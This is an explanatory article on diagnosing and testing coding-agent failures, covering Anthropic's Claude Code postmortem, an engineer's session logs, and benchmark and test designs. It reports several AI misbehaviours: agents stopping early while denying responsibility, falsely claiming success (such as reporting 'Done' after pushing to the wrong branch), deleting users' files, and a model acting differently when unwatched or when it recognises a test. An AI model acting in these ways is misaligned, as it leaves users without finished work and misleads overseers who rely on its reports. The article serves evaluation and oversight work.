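Anthropic later ran its code-review tool on the faulty changes. With access to the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 didn't. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which changes to check, and it doesn't say how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise on sound changes.

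Anthropic had tested the word limit for several weeks without seeing any sign of harm. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place, and Anthropic removed the limit immediately. With enough evaluations, one small drop could be chance, though seeing it in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic also says that the limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the same line may not cause a 3% drop in a different prompt.

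The timing added to the confusion, since two of the changes were in effect together from March 26 to April 7 and none from April 10 to April 16. A user who had set `high` effort and never returned to a session after more than an hour away would have noticed nothing until the word limit took effect. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It says users made the fixes possible by sending reports through the `/feedback` command or posting specific, reproducible examples.

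Anthropic's evaluations had missed similar problems the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping server bugs in August and September 2025. One of them sent some requests to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. But about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The evaluations missed the decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, but seven months later its evaluations missed two more faults, both in the harness.

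OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a team working on nothing else for a week found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that performance fell with each compaction in a session, and that a growing share of sessions used compaction. Some users may therefore have seen worse results because their sessions had grown longer, even where Codex hadn't changed.

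### Criticism of Anthropic's account

The most common complaint was about how long Anthropic took to explain the problems. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, points out that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. Jethwa says developers most need notices during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible, and that some users felt "gaslit".

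Critics also doubted the stated motives because all three changes would tend to reduce how much computing power each user consumed. Anthropic told Nolan that compute was a constraint across the industry, but maintains that it never degrades its models on purpose. In a Hacker News thread started by mfiguiere, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said old reasoning was deleted to conserve users' allowances, since a single message in a resumed session of 900,000 tokens could use up a large part of a user's allowance. Users replied that they would have liked to make that choice themselves. Their objection applies even to the feature as designed, because it would still have deleted reasoning once without asking.

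The 2026 account also doesn't give the share of requests affected by any of the changes, though in 2025 Anthropic published that figure for one of the three bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that users had seen Claude Code hand work to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, which was visible only in the detailed logs. To a developer, this would look as if the main model had got worse.

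InfoQ also describes a user who found brevity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the word limit. The user wrote a hook to counter five faults and got better results, which InfoQ takes as confirmation that the limit did harm. But the hook countered several instructions at once, so the better results don't show that the word limit in particular did harm.

### One engineer's logs

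In early April, before Anthropic published its account, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's public tracker. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes Laurenzo's conclusion that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Claude wrote the report behind the issue, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), from one engineer's logs, covering 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1.

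The engineer had built a stop hook that searched Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases and sent Claude back to work if it found one. The report counts 173 such cases in the 17 days after March 8 and none before, and sorts them as follows.

| Type of phrase | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | 73 | "not caused by my changes" |
| Asking permission | 40 | "should I continue?" |
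| Stopping early | 18 | "good stopping point" |
| Accepting a limitation | 14 | "future work" |
| Blaming the session's length | 4 | "continue in a new session" |

The counts by type add up to only 149, while the report's daily counts add up to 176, even though they leave out some projects. Only 62 of the cases in the table are about stopping, asking to continue or session length.

The zero before March 8 is the weakest number because the hook couldn't fire before it existed, and the engineer added each phrase only after Claude had used it to avoid work. A fair comparison would require searching the older messages for the same phrases.

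The hook would also wrongly flag "I fixed the existing bug" as denying responsibility, because it matches words anywhere in a message. It fires only once before letting the agent stop, so it would miss a second excuse in the same turn.

Other measures don't depend on the hook. Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited in the period the report calls good (January 30 to February 12), but only 2.0 after March 8. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The engineer interrupted Claude 0.9 times per thousand tool calls in the good period and 5.9 times after March 8. Reading less before editing could plausibly lead to worse work.

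The report blames the failures on shorter thinking, and says the decline coincides with the date when Claude Code began to hide the model's thinking from local logs. Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the change affected only what users saw, not how much the model thought. Cherny suggested two other causes, the lower default effort and adaptive thinking, which was introduced with Opus 4.6 on February 9 and lets the model decide how long to think.

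The report's own data don't fit the first explanation well. By its estimate, the median length of Claude's thinking fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, before the logs were hidden or the default was lowered. It was about 560 in the first days of March and 600 after March 12, so it hardly changed when the default did. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), Laurenzo replied that the team had already been using maximum effort, in which case the lower default wouldn't have affected them.

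Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. A later post by Cherny (bcherny) gives some direct evidence from five transcripts a user submitted. Every request used `high` effort, but Claude did no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number. Cherny suggested a setting that turns adaptive thinking off. One user in that thread said the setting made a huge difference, but another got similarly poor results with it on. Anthropic's April account doesn't mention adaptive thinking.

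A change of model could also explain part of the decline. The report's baseline for thinking ends on February 8, the day before the date Cherny gives for Opus 4.6, so the report may be comparing two models. The engineer's workload also grew in early March, from at most three sessions at a time to between five and ten or more, spread over ten projects. Requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. An engineer supervising ten agents has less time for each and more chances to see one stop.

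The baseline also rests on little data. Most of the January logs had been deleted, and the percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the good period, compared with about 15,000 after March 8. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, though the report counts both weeks as good.

The logs are good evidence that this engineer's sessions changed, though they do little to explain why. They were still useful because they gave Anthropic a record of behaviour, with dates, to explain at a time when, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*, an outside daily benchmark of Claude Code showed nothing unusual.

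### Tracing the first error in a failed run

The original mistake can be hard to find even in a complete trace, because the failure it causes may only become visible much later. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for that first mistake in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error entered, whether anything contradicted it and whether any agent responded.

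Errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In the 200-pass migration, that would be around pass 36, during the eighth file. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The agents tried to recover in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but never fully removed the error. In a typical case, an agent noticed it was in a loop and changed its next action, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

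These findings suggest that a developer should read a trace from the beginning instead of starting at the failure. They are less useful for estimating how often agents overlook evidence, because the sample has no successful runs, in which agents may notice and correct similar errors. Claude also knew that each run had failed, which makes an early misstep easier to see. No person checked a sample of Claude's records, though in 59% of the 88 runs with human labels, Claude put the start of the problem within one step of where people had put it. Most of the runs were short attempts to answer questions, with a median of 9 steps for one system and 33 for the other.

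Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of one benchmark, without relying on Claude's judgement, and found that 26 of the 58 runs in one part of it (45%) had crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the agent in charge. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

The benchmark's human annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25 cases, most often the one that browsed the web. They may be right that the agent they blamed made an earlier mistake. But a researcher who uses their labels to compare models would blame a model for an answer that came from a script.

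### What each source of evidence misses

Nobody has a complete count of these failures, and each way of finding them has its own gaps.

| Source | Likely to miss | Likely to overstate |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback sent from inside the product | Failures that users don't notice | Failures that interrupt or annoy people |
| Public issue trackers and forums | Trouble in private projects, and among people who don't post | Heavy users' problems, and any problem already in the news |
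| Traces | Faults with no recognisable wording, and deleted sessions | Harmless messages that match a search |
| Staff use | Faults that appear only in the public version or in unfamiliar habits of work | Faults in features still under test |
| System cards | Faults that arrive with later harness changes or users' own plugins | Faults that a test is designed to provoke |

User feedback is least effective at catching false completion, but it can be very useful once a user notices a problem. OpenAI changed Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a conversation to the exact hardware that served it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. At Anthropic, privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported, so a complaint without a transcript may leave them little to examine.

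Public posts don't include the total number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them. They also mix different faults, such as early stops and network problems.

When staff use the product themselves, engineers have full access to what happened, but staff may not be running the same setup as customers. OpenAI saw no immediate problems in its own use of Codex, and moved all its employees to the public setup for the investigation. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.

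A system card is a report, published with a new model, on how the developer tested the model's abilities and behaviour. The tests usually involve simulated tasks, sometimes with a review of the developer's own use. Before any customer uses the model, these tests can reveal that it misreports its work or gets around restrictions. But they give a poor estimate of how often the model will misbehave in a migration, because the simulations are designed to tempt it.

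System cards also become outdated when the harness changes. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so a card published with it couldn't have covered the new effort default in March or the bug that followed. The changelog and post-incident reports are more informative about faults like these.

### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can narrow down the cause by repeating the same job and changing one part of the setup at a time. Every run should start from the same saved version of the code and use the same request. Each setup needs several runs because an agent's behavior varies from run to run.

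1. Save the trace, and write down the model, effort level, harness version, instruction files and installed extensions.
2. Check how the run ended. A crash, a usage limit or a content filter may explain it without any further tests.
3. Repeat the job with nothing changed, including the session's length and any idle time. If the failure doesn't come back, the later steps can't identify its cause.
4. Turn off all skills, plugins, hooks and outside tools. If the failure disappears, turn half of them back on, and keep halving the group that causes it.
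5. Restore the extensions and cut the instruction files and saved notes to the minimum the job needs. If that helps, put the lines back in groups.
6. Restore the instructions and use an earlier version of the harness, or run the same model in a different one.
7. Restore the harness and change only the model.
8. Return to the original setup, remove only the suspected cause and then put it back. The failure should disappear and return.

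In steps 6 and 7, the developer should set the effort level explicitly, because the default can differ between versions and models. The size of the context window also matters. Vaughan (2026) reports that Codex cut the window for GPT-5.6 Sol from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 in July 2026. With the same model and prompts, an agent would have had to compact its context about 37% more often, with more chances to lose an instruction such as the one about `billing`.

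The results can still be ambiguous. Suppose the migration agent stops early this often (the numbers are invented):

| Setup | Runs that stopped early |
|---|---|
| Original | 7 of 10 |
| No extensions | 6 of 10 |
| Minimal instructions | 7 of 10 |
| Earlier harness version | 1 of 10 |
| Different model | 2 of 10 |

The new harness is a more likely cause than the original model, because that model worked well in the earlier harness. The second model may simply be better at recovering from whatever the new version does wrong. The developer could next check the changelog between the two harness versions.

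Some failures need several conditions at once. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. Most often, the user had given Codex full access without its usual protections, and the model tried to redirect the setting that identifies the user's home folder but deleted the real folder by mistake. Either restoring the protections or correcting the model's mistake could have prevented the damage. When any one of several changes makes a failure disappear, each looks like a fix for the whole cause.

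When either of two faults is enough to cause a failure, fixing only one may appear to have no effect. For example, if a plugin and a line in CLAUDE.md both tell the agent to ask before large changes, removing just one will seem to do nothing. When no single change helps, the developer should start from a minimal setup and add parts back one by one.

A developer can't inspect the model provider's servers, and repeating a job may not reveal a fault there. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so ten runs in a row could have failed for that reason alone. Running the same model through another cloud provider is a better check. At the incident's peak, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's service but only 0.18% on Amazon's.

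## What tests would catch these failures before release?

Most tests of coding agents give the agent a set of short tasks in clean folders and report the share it solves. Such a test could miss every fault in the 40-file migration. The sessions never sit idle, and they rarely fill the context window, so the harness rarely has to compact the conversation. The agent usually has no CLAUDE.md with a year's worth of rules and no plugin from an outside author. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) covers 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, and neither of the harnesses used ever compacted the conversation.

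Longer benchmarks can hide faults too. Salle and colleagues point out that most set a fixed goal, include no user messages along the way, and save progress in files, so the agent can recover nearly everything that compaction drops except the rules. When they ran PaperBench, in which agents reproduce research papers, their harness told the agent to take the next step whenever it sent a message without a tool call. They chose this version "because agents tend to stop early". That is sensible for measuring research ability, but it means the score doesn't reflect whether agents would have stopped early on their own.

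A single score also doesn't show why a run failed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max sketched a hypothesis, wrote "Ready for your next instruction" and stopped after about 65 seconds. The run scored zero, the same score an agent gets if it works for hours and produces nothing usable.

The share of tasks an agent solves can hold steady while its behaviour gets worse. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave agents between 5 and 100 skills. As the number grew, the share of opened skills that the task needed fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the share of tasks solved rose from 36.4% to 39.3%.

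### Existing tests that come closer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, which lengthens tasks one level at a time. It defines a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's mistakes don't make a task count as longer. Buying headphones under a price limit, for example, takes eight actions. To lengthen a task, the researchers either insert a step that no agent can skip, such as a permission check, or join several tasks into one. Each level keeps the tasks from the level below.

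In more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks, success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came very early in web tasks and later in operating-system and database tasks.

A model then labelled the failed runs with seven causes:

- trouble with the environment
- misread instructions
- false assumptions
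- planning errors
- "catastrophic forgetting", which covers rules still in the context that the agent no longer heeds
- errors that build on earlier errors
- memory limits, which cover information that has left the context.

The fifth and seventh labels separate two kinds of instruction loss, which a pass rate can't do. But no label covers an agent that stops when it could continue, so a migration abandoned at file 23 would be classed as something like a planning failure. Both models are also old, and a run of eight actions is much shorter than one of 200 passes. The method should stay useful after these scores are out of date, because testers can keep adding levels until a new model fails.

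For instruction-following, the closest match is *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 simulated coding projects. Each project has a file of standing rules, about seven user messages and an average of 91 constraints to check. The best of 11 models, GLM-5.2, met 80.4% of the constraints but met all of them in only 12.7% of turns. Claude Opus 4.6 met 82.4% of constraints in the first two turns and 76.2% in turns nine and ten, while the share of turns in which it met every constraint fell from 19.0% to 2.3%.

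Agents followed rules in the standing file more consistently over time than rules in user messages. Replacing an earlier rule caused more failures than adding a new one. The harness also affected results, with GLM-5.2 meeting 80.4% of the constraints in Claude Code but 76.8% in OpenCode. However, the benchmark leaves out database migrations, and ten messages is a short session for an agent that works overnight.

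*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests compaction on 200 tasks that had been solved in all three trial runs without it. After compaction, models solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and the best model solved 68.5%. Compaction doesn't account for the whole drop from 100%, because some of these tasks would have failed a fourth run anyway. For example, a task that an agent normally solves 80% of the time has about an even chance of passing all three trials (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), but still has a 20% chance of failing the next run without compaction.

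*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that agents seldom solve without the right skill (16.8%) but usually solve with it (67.6%). It scores the choice of skills with F1, which falls if the agent misses a skill it needs or picks one it doesn't. In a separate test, models only had to choose skills from a growing library. The score fell by at least 0.10 after about 45 extra skills for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 195 for Claude Opus 4.7. Extra skills did more harm when they resembled the right one. With 50 extra skills, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 if they were unrelated and 0.59 if they were closely similar. In real work, scores would probably fall with fewer extra skills, since Liu and colleagues found that models choose skills much better when they don't also have to do the task.

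Some of these measures are already saturated, meaning that strong models score so high that the measure can't separate them:

- **Choosing skills when only the right ones are installed:** Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both score 100% in Zhu and colleagues' test.
- **Simple fixed rules:** Models almost always obey Wen and colleagues' rules about file encoding and location.
- **Producing a program that runs:** The six models they report on managed this in 90% to 98% of projects.

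Li and colleagues report that SkillsBench includes some tasks that every model solves with skills and others that no model solves, so only the remaining tasks are useful for comparing models. The benchmark as a whole isn't saturated.

### Five tests on the migration

No test described above covers idle sessions or contradictory instructions, and none records how an agent stopped at each effort level. A developer of a model or harness could fill those gaps by running the old and new versions through five tests built on the migration.

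| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing | Effort level and number of files | Share of files converted, and how the turn ended |
| Rules | Number of compactions | Share of rules obeyed after each file |
| Contradictions | Which source gives which instruction, and in what order | How often the expected source wins |
| Skills | 5, 50 or 150 installed skills | Precision and recall of the skills loaded |
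| Idle hour | Length of a break after file 18 | Repeated mistakes, and reasoning missing from requests |

### Test 1: finishing the job

To test for early stopping, the tester asks the agent in one message to migrate every file off an old library, then sends no further replies. The tester runs this at `low`, `medium` and `high` effort, with stop hooks and goals turned off so that the first reply without a tool call ends the run. A script then counts the files that still call the old library. Repeating the test with 10, 20 and 40 files would show whether the agent becomes more likely to stop at each step as a run goes on, or whether the risk per step stays the same and adds up over more steps.

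The tester also classifies the last message as one of the six forms of early stop, a correct report of completion, or a justified pause. Runs that hit a step limit need a separate category. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), another test of how coding agents end their runs, includes these runs in the total. Dropping them would make an agent that often runs out of steps look better than it is.

Tests should measure false claims of success separately. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, instructs each agent to state whether it succeeded. Its three agents wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. Most runs without a claim had hit a budget limit, so the benchmark counts them separately from wrong claims.

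Passing tests are not enough to confirm an agent's claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after uploading its changes to a different branch from the one the request was about. For the migration, the script should therefore inspect the converted files and the `billing` folder as well as run the tests.

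Some copies of the project should contain a good reason to stop, such as file 24 needing a password that only the developer has. The agent should then convert the other 39 files and ask for the password. Without such copies, an agent that never stops for anything would get the best score.

### Test 2: keeping the rules

The agent works under ten rules that a script can check, such as running the tests after each file, adding a line to the change log, installing no new packages and not changing `billing`. Five are in CLAUDE.md and five are in the opening message, and the tester swaps the two sets between copies of the project. After each file, the script records which rules the agent obeyed.

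At file 18, the tester saves the session and continues it twice, once with a forced compaction and once without. Any consistent difference is due to the compaction. The tester also searches the summary for each rule. If the agent breaks a rule that is missing from its context, the compaction removed it. If the rule is still there, the agent either overrode it or no longer gave it enough weight. Repeating this with five compactions shows how fast the losses accumulate.

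A test only checks a rule if the agent has a reason to break it. In the migration, the faulty helper in `billing` provides that reason at file 31, but an agent that stops at file 23 never reaches it. The tester should report how many runs reached file 31, and start some from a saved session at file 30 so that enough do. It is also worth changing one rule partway through, because agents often failed to handle such changes in Wen and colleagues' test.

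Rules that a script can check may be easier for agents to follow than the average rule. In *AI agents say "COMPLETED" after doing 80% of the job*, Dudek reports that Claude Code, when building software, followed yes-or-no rules nearly 100% of the time but rules that required judgement 30% to 70% of the time. These are one developer's counts, but they fit the near-perfect scores on simple rules in the larger benchmark. A good result on this test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will obey a rule such as "match the style of the surrounding code".

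### Test 3: contradictory sources

The tester gives the agent two contradictory instructions, after writing down which one the agent should follow. There is no settled rule for how a skill ranks against other instructions, so the tester has to choose one. In this test, the user's limits take priority over any skill.

| Conflict | Expected winner |
|---|---|
| The request puts the settings file in `config/`, and the skill puts it in `src/db/` | The request |
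| CLAUDE.md requires tests after every file, and the skill advises one run at the end | CLAUDE.md |
| CLAUDE.md requires one commit per file, and the developer asks for a single commit | The developer's request |
| One source protects `billing`, and the other includes a step that edits it | The prohibition, wherever it appears |
| Two skills disagree about commits | Either, if the agent reports the conflict |

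The tester needs four versions of each conflict, to vary both which source gives which instruction and which source the agent sees first. To show the agent a CLAUDE.md rule after a skill, the tester can put the rule in a subfolder's CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads only when the agent opens a file in that subfolder.

The swaps matter because an agent can pick the right instruction for the wrong reason. In the second conflict, an agent that always obeys the latest instruction would score 100% in one order and 0% in the other. An agent that prefers to test once at the end would score differently depending on which source gave that advice. Both agents would average 50%, so the average alone would not distinguish them.

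The tester should also record how often the agent mentions the conflict. Existing benchmarks offer little help with this. Wen and colleagues, for example, designed theirs to avoid the ambiguity that arises when standing rules and user messages conflict.

### Test 4: triggering skills

Precision is the share of loaded skills that the job needed, and recall is the share of needed skills that the agent loaded. If the migration needs `db-migration` and `git-style`, but the agent loads `db-migration` and an irrelevant `sql-report`, precision and recall are both 50%. The two should stay separate because they have different remedies. Low recall means needed skills go unused, while low precision means irrelevant instructions take up context.

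The tester runs the same requests with 5, 50 and 150 skills installed. Some of the added skills should closely resemble the needed ones, and no request should name a skill. For requests that need no skill, the tester counts how often the agent loads none. The tester also runs the requests with only the needed skills installed to get a baseline. Dong and colleagues measure the loss due to discovery as the gap between this baseline and the result with the full library.

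The tester should save the skill list exactly as the model received it. With a 200,000-token window, Claude Code would list most of the 150 skills by name only, so low recall might be caused by the harness rather than the model.

The tester also needs to define "loaded". With 100 skills available, agents in Jiang and colleagues' experiment accessed most of the skills they needed but had very low precision, so they must have opened many others. Liu and colleagues found that agents rarely loaded an unneeded skill. The models differed, but the two groups may also have counted loads differently. An agent that prints every file in the skills folder opens all the skills without choosing any, so the tester should count such searches separately from deliberate loads.

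### Test 5: an idle hour

The tester saves the session at file 18, after the agent has tried and rejected a bulk search-and-replace. The tester then continues one copy immediately and another after 61 idle minutes. A third can wait overnight. For each copy, the tester counts how often the agent retries the bulk replacement or rereads files it has already dealt with.

A script should also inspect the requests that the harness sends. The idle-session bug of March 2026 kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, but the first request after the idle period would have looked correct, so the test has to continue for several turns. It should run on the public version of the product with ordinary settings.

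This test costs the least to run of the five. Hundreds of sessions can sit idle at once without using tokens, and if the harness deletes text every time, a handful of runs will reveal it. Detecting a change in the model's behaviour takes far more runs.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the old version finishes 80% of migrations and the new one 77%. Testers usually want at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its *power*). For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent runs per version is then about

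*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here that is 7.84 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) offers a shortcut, 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference, which gives about 3,000. Smaller differences quickly become impractical to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required.

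| Success rate falls from 80% to | Independent runs per version |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 80 |
| 70% | about 290 |
| 75% | about 1,100 |
| 77% | about 2,900 |
| 79% | about 25,600 |

Many published comparisons rely on far fewer. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks with the same setup, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes its output repeatable, didn't remove the variation.

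Computing resources also affect test scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on a set of command-line tasks with unlimited resources than with strict limits. Some tasks failed under strict limits because the system killed programs for using too much memory. The two versions being compared should therefore run on the same machines over the same days.

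Ruling out rare failures takes many test runs. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 runs without a failure rule out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The lower limit matters for a fault such as editing another team's folder, which could do serious damage even if it happened only once in 500 jobs.

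The tester also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Test 3 has 20 combinations of conflict, source and order, so at the 5% threshold about one will seem to have changed even if the two versions are identical. The tester should repeat any surprising result on new projects before acting on it.

### Pairs and repeats

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce these numbers. Most tasks will have the same outcome under both versions, and only those with different outcomes are evidence of a change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only those tasks.

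Suppose the new version fails on 6.5% of all tasks where the old one succeeded, and succeeds on 3.5% where the old one failed. The net fall is still 3 points, but detecting it takes only about 870 tasks, each run once per version. Running both versions on the same tasks helps because some tasks are hard for both. If the outcomes were unrelated, the versions would disagree on about 34% of tasks, and the tester would again need about 2,900 tasks.

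Repeating the same task cannot replace adding new ones. Running the migration 2,900 times with each version would show precisely how the versions compare on that migration, but almost nothing about how they compare on other jobs. Nor do 100 runs of 40 files give 4,000 independent results, because an agent that stops after file 23 leaves all 17 remaining files unconverted.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for how much repeated runs improve precision when the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%. By that formula, running 300 tasks ten times each is about as precise as running 750 different tasks once, and no number of repeats would make those 300 tasks more precise than 900 different tasks run once. Treating related results as independent can make the margin of error look less than a third of its true size. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) avoids this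 mistake by grouping its 180 runs by task, which gives 60 groups.

Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison, because differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out and most of the remaining variation is between runs, which repeats reduce. But even a careful design can miss small differences. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans an experiment with 288 starting points from 144 tasks and three runs of each per condition. It estimates that this design could reliably detect only differences of 8 to 10 points, although an earlier draft had claimed 4 to 5.

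Running each test several times also measures consistency, which matters when nobody is there to retry a failed task. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

### Automated judges

Scripts can count converted files, but sorting thousands of agents' final messages by type of early stop requires a person or a model. Wen and colleagues compared automated verdicts on 400 constraints with human verdicts. Model judges agreed with people 92.4% of the time, and scripts 92.1%. The scripts did no better partly because a model had written them, and a script can check the wrong thing. When judging whether a feature worked, the model judges agreed with people 85.5% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

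HORIZON's judge has weaker support. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.84 between the judge and a person (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but they used only one person and 40 runs for this comparison. Two people labelling 40 runs reached a kappa of only 0.61, so people can disagree about how to apply the categories.

Judges cause most trouble when the fault is rare. Suppose 2% of runs end in false completion, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag 6.7% of all runs, and only about a quarter of the flagged runs will be real cases. A tester who knows both error rates can correct the total:

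true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) gives 2% again. The correction depends on accurate error rates, so people need to label a sample that includes both runs the judge passed and runs it flagged.

Changing the judge can also change the result. Salle and colleagues found that compaction dropped 19% of users' constraints according to one judge and 24.5% according to another. A tester comparing two versions of an agent should use the same judge for both. Even then, the judge may make different mistakes on the new version if its reports are longer or more confident.

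### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Fable 5.1 behaves differently when told that nobody is watching, and believing that someone will grade its work could also affect it. If that belief made the model more careful, the test would underestimate these failures.

An agent can easily tell it is being tested if the task involves an invented shop with no project history and a tempting bug inside the one forbidden folder. Testers can make the test harder to recognise by using real code with its full history, varying the traps, and keeping the tasks unpublished. If the model's reasoning is visible, they can also search it for remarks about being tested, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it there. Comparing the results with real use is a better check. If an agent stops early in 2% of test runs but users have to type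 "continue" in 10% of similar sessions, the test is missing something.

### What it costs

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, says that solving a single task in a complex agent test often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens. Even at $100 a run, detecting the fall from 80% to 77% with 2,900 independent runs per version would cost $580,000. The paired design with 870 tasks would cost $174,000. Testing multiple effort levels, or multiple models that the harness supports, would multiply these costs.

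Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. At these prices, few developers could afford a full set of 200-pass jobs each time. A cheaper plan is to check the harness with scripts after every change, run a few dozen long jobs each night to catch large drops, and reserve the big paired comparison for new models and new defaults. Starting from saved sessions also cuts costs, because testing what happens at file 31 doesn't require rerunning the first 30 files.

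### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic has promised to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change has to run for a while before the rollout continues.

The main advantage of real sessions is scale. If a fault affects one session in 1,000, a test with 300 runs has a 26% chance of producing it at least once, while 50,000 real sessions would produce it about 50 times. Real sessions also contain combinations that no tester would think of, such as two plugins with clashing hooks in a project that someone reopens after a weekend.

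A staged release also provides a comparison group. If Anthropic had given the idle-session change to a random 5% of users, it could have compared their resumed sessions with everyone else's during the same week. Higher token use in the 5% group would probably have been an early sign of the bug. Developers should assign versions by user rather than by session, because one person's sessions resemble each other. Early-access volunteers are a poor sample, as they probably work differently from most users.

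Real sessions, however, have no known right answer. The developer can count how often people type "continue", interrupt the agent or undo its edits, but those counts leave out false completions that nobody notices. Only a test with a known right answer can measure these reliably. Any fault also affects early users. That may be acceptable if the agent asks too many questions, but a developer should test for deleted files or edits to a protected folder before any user gets the new version.
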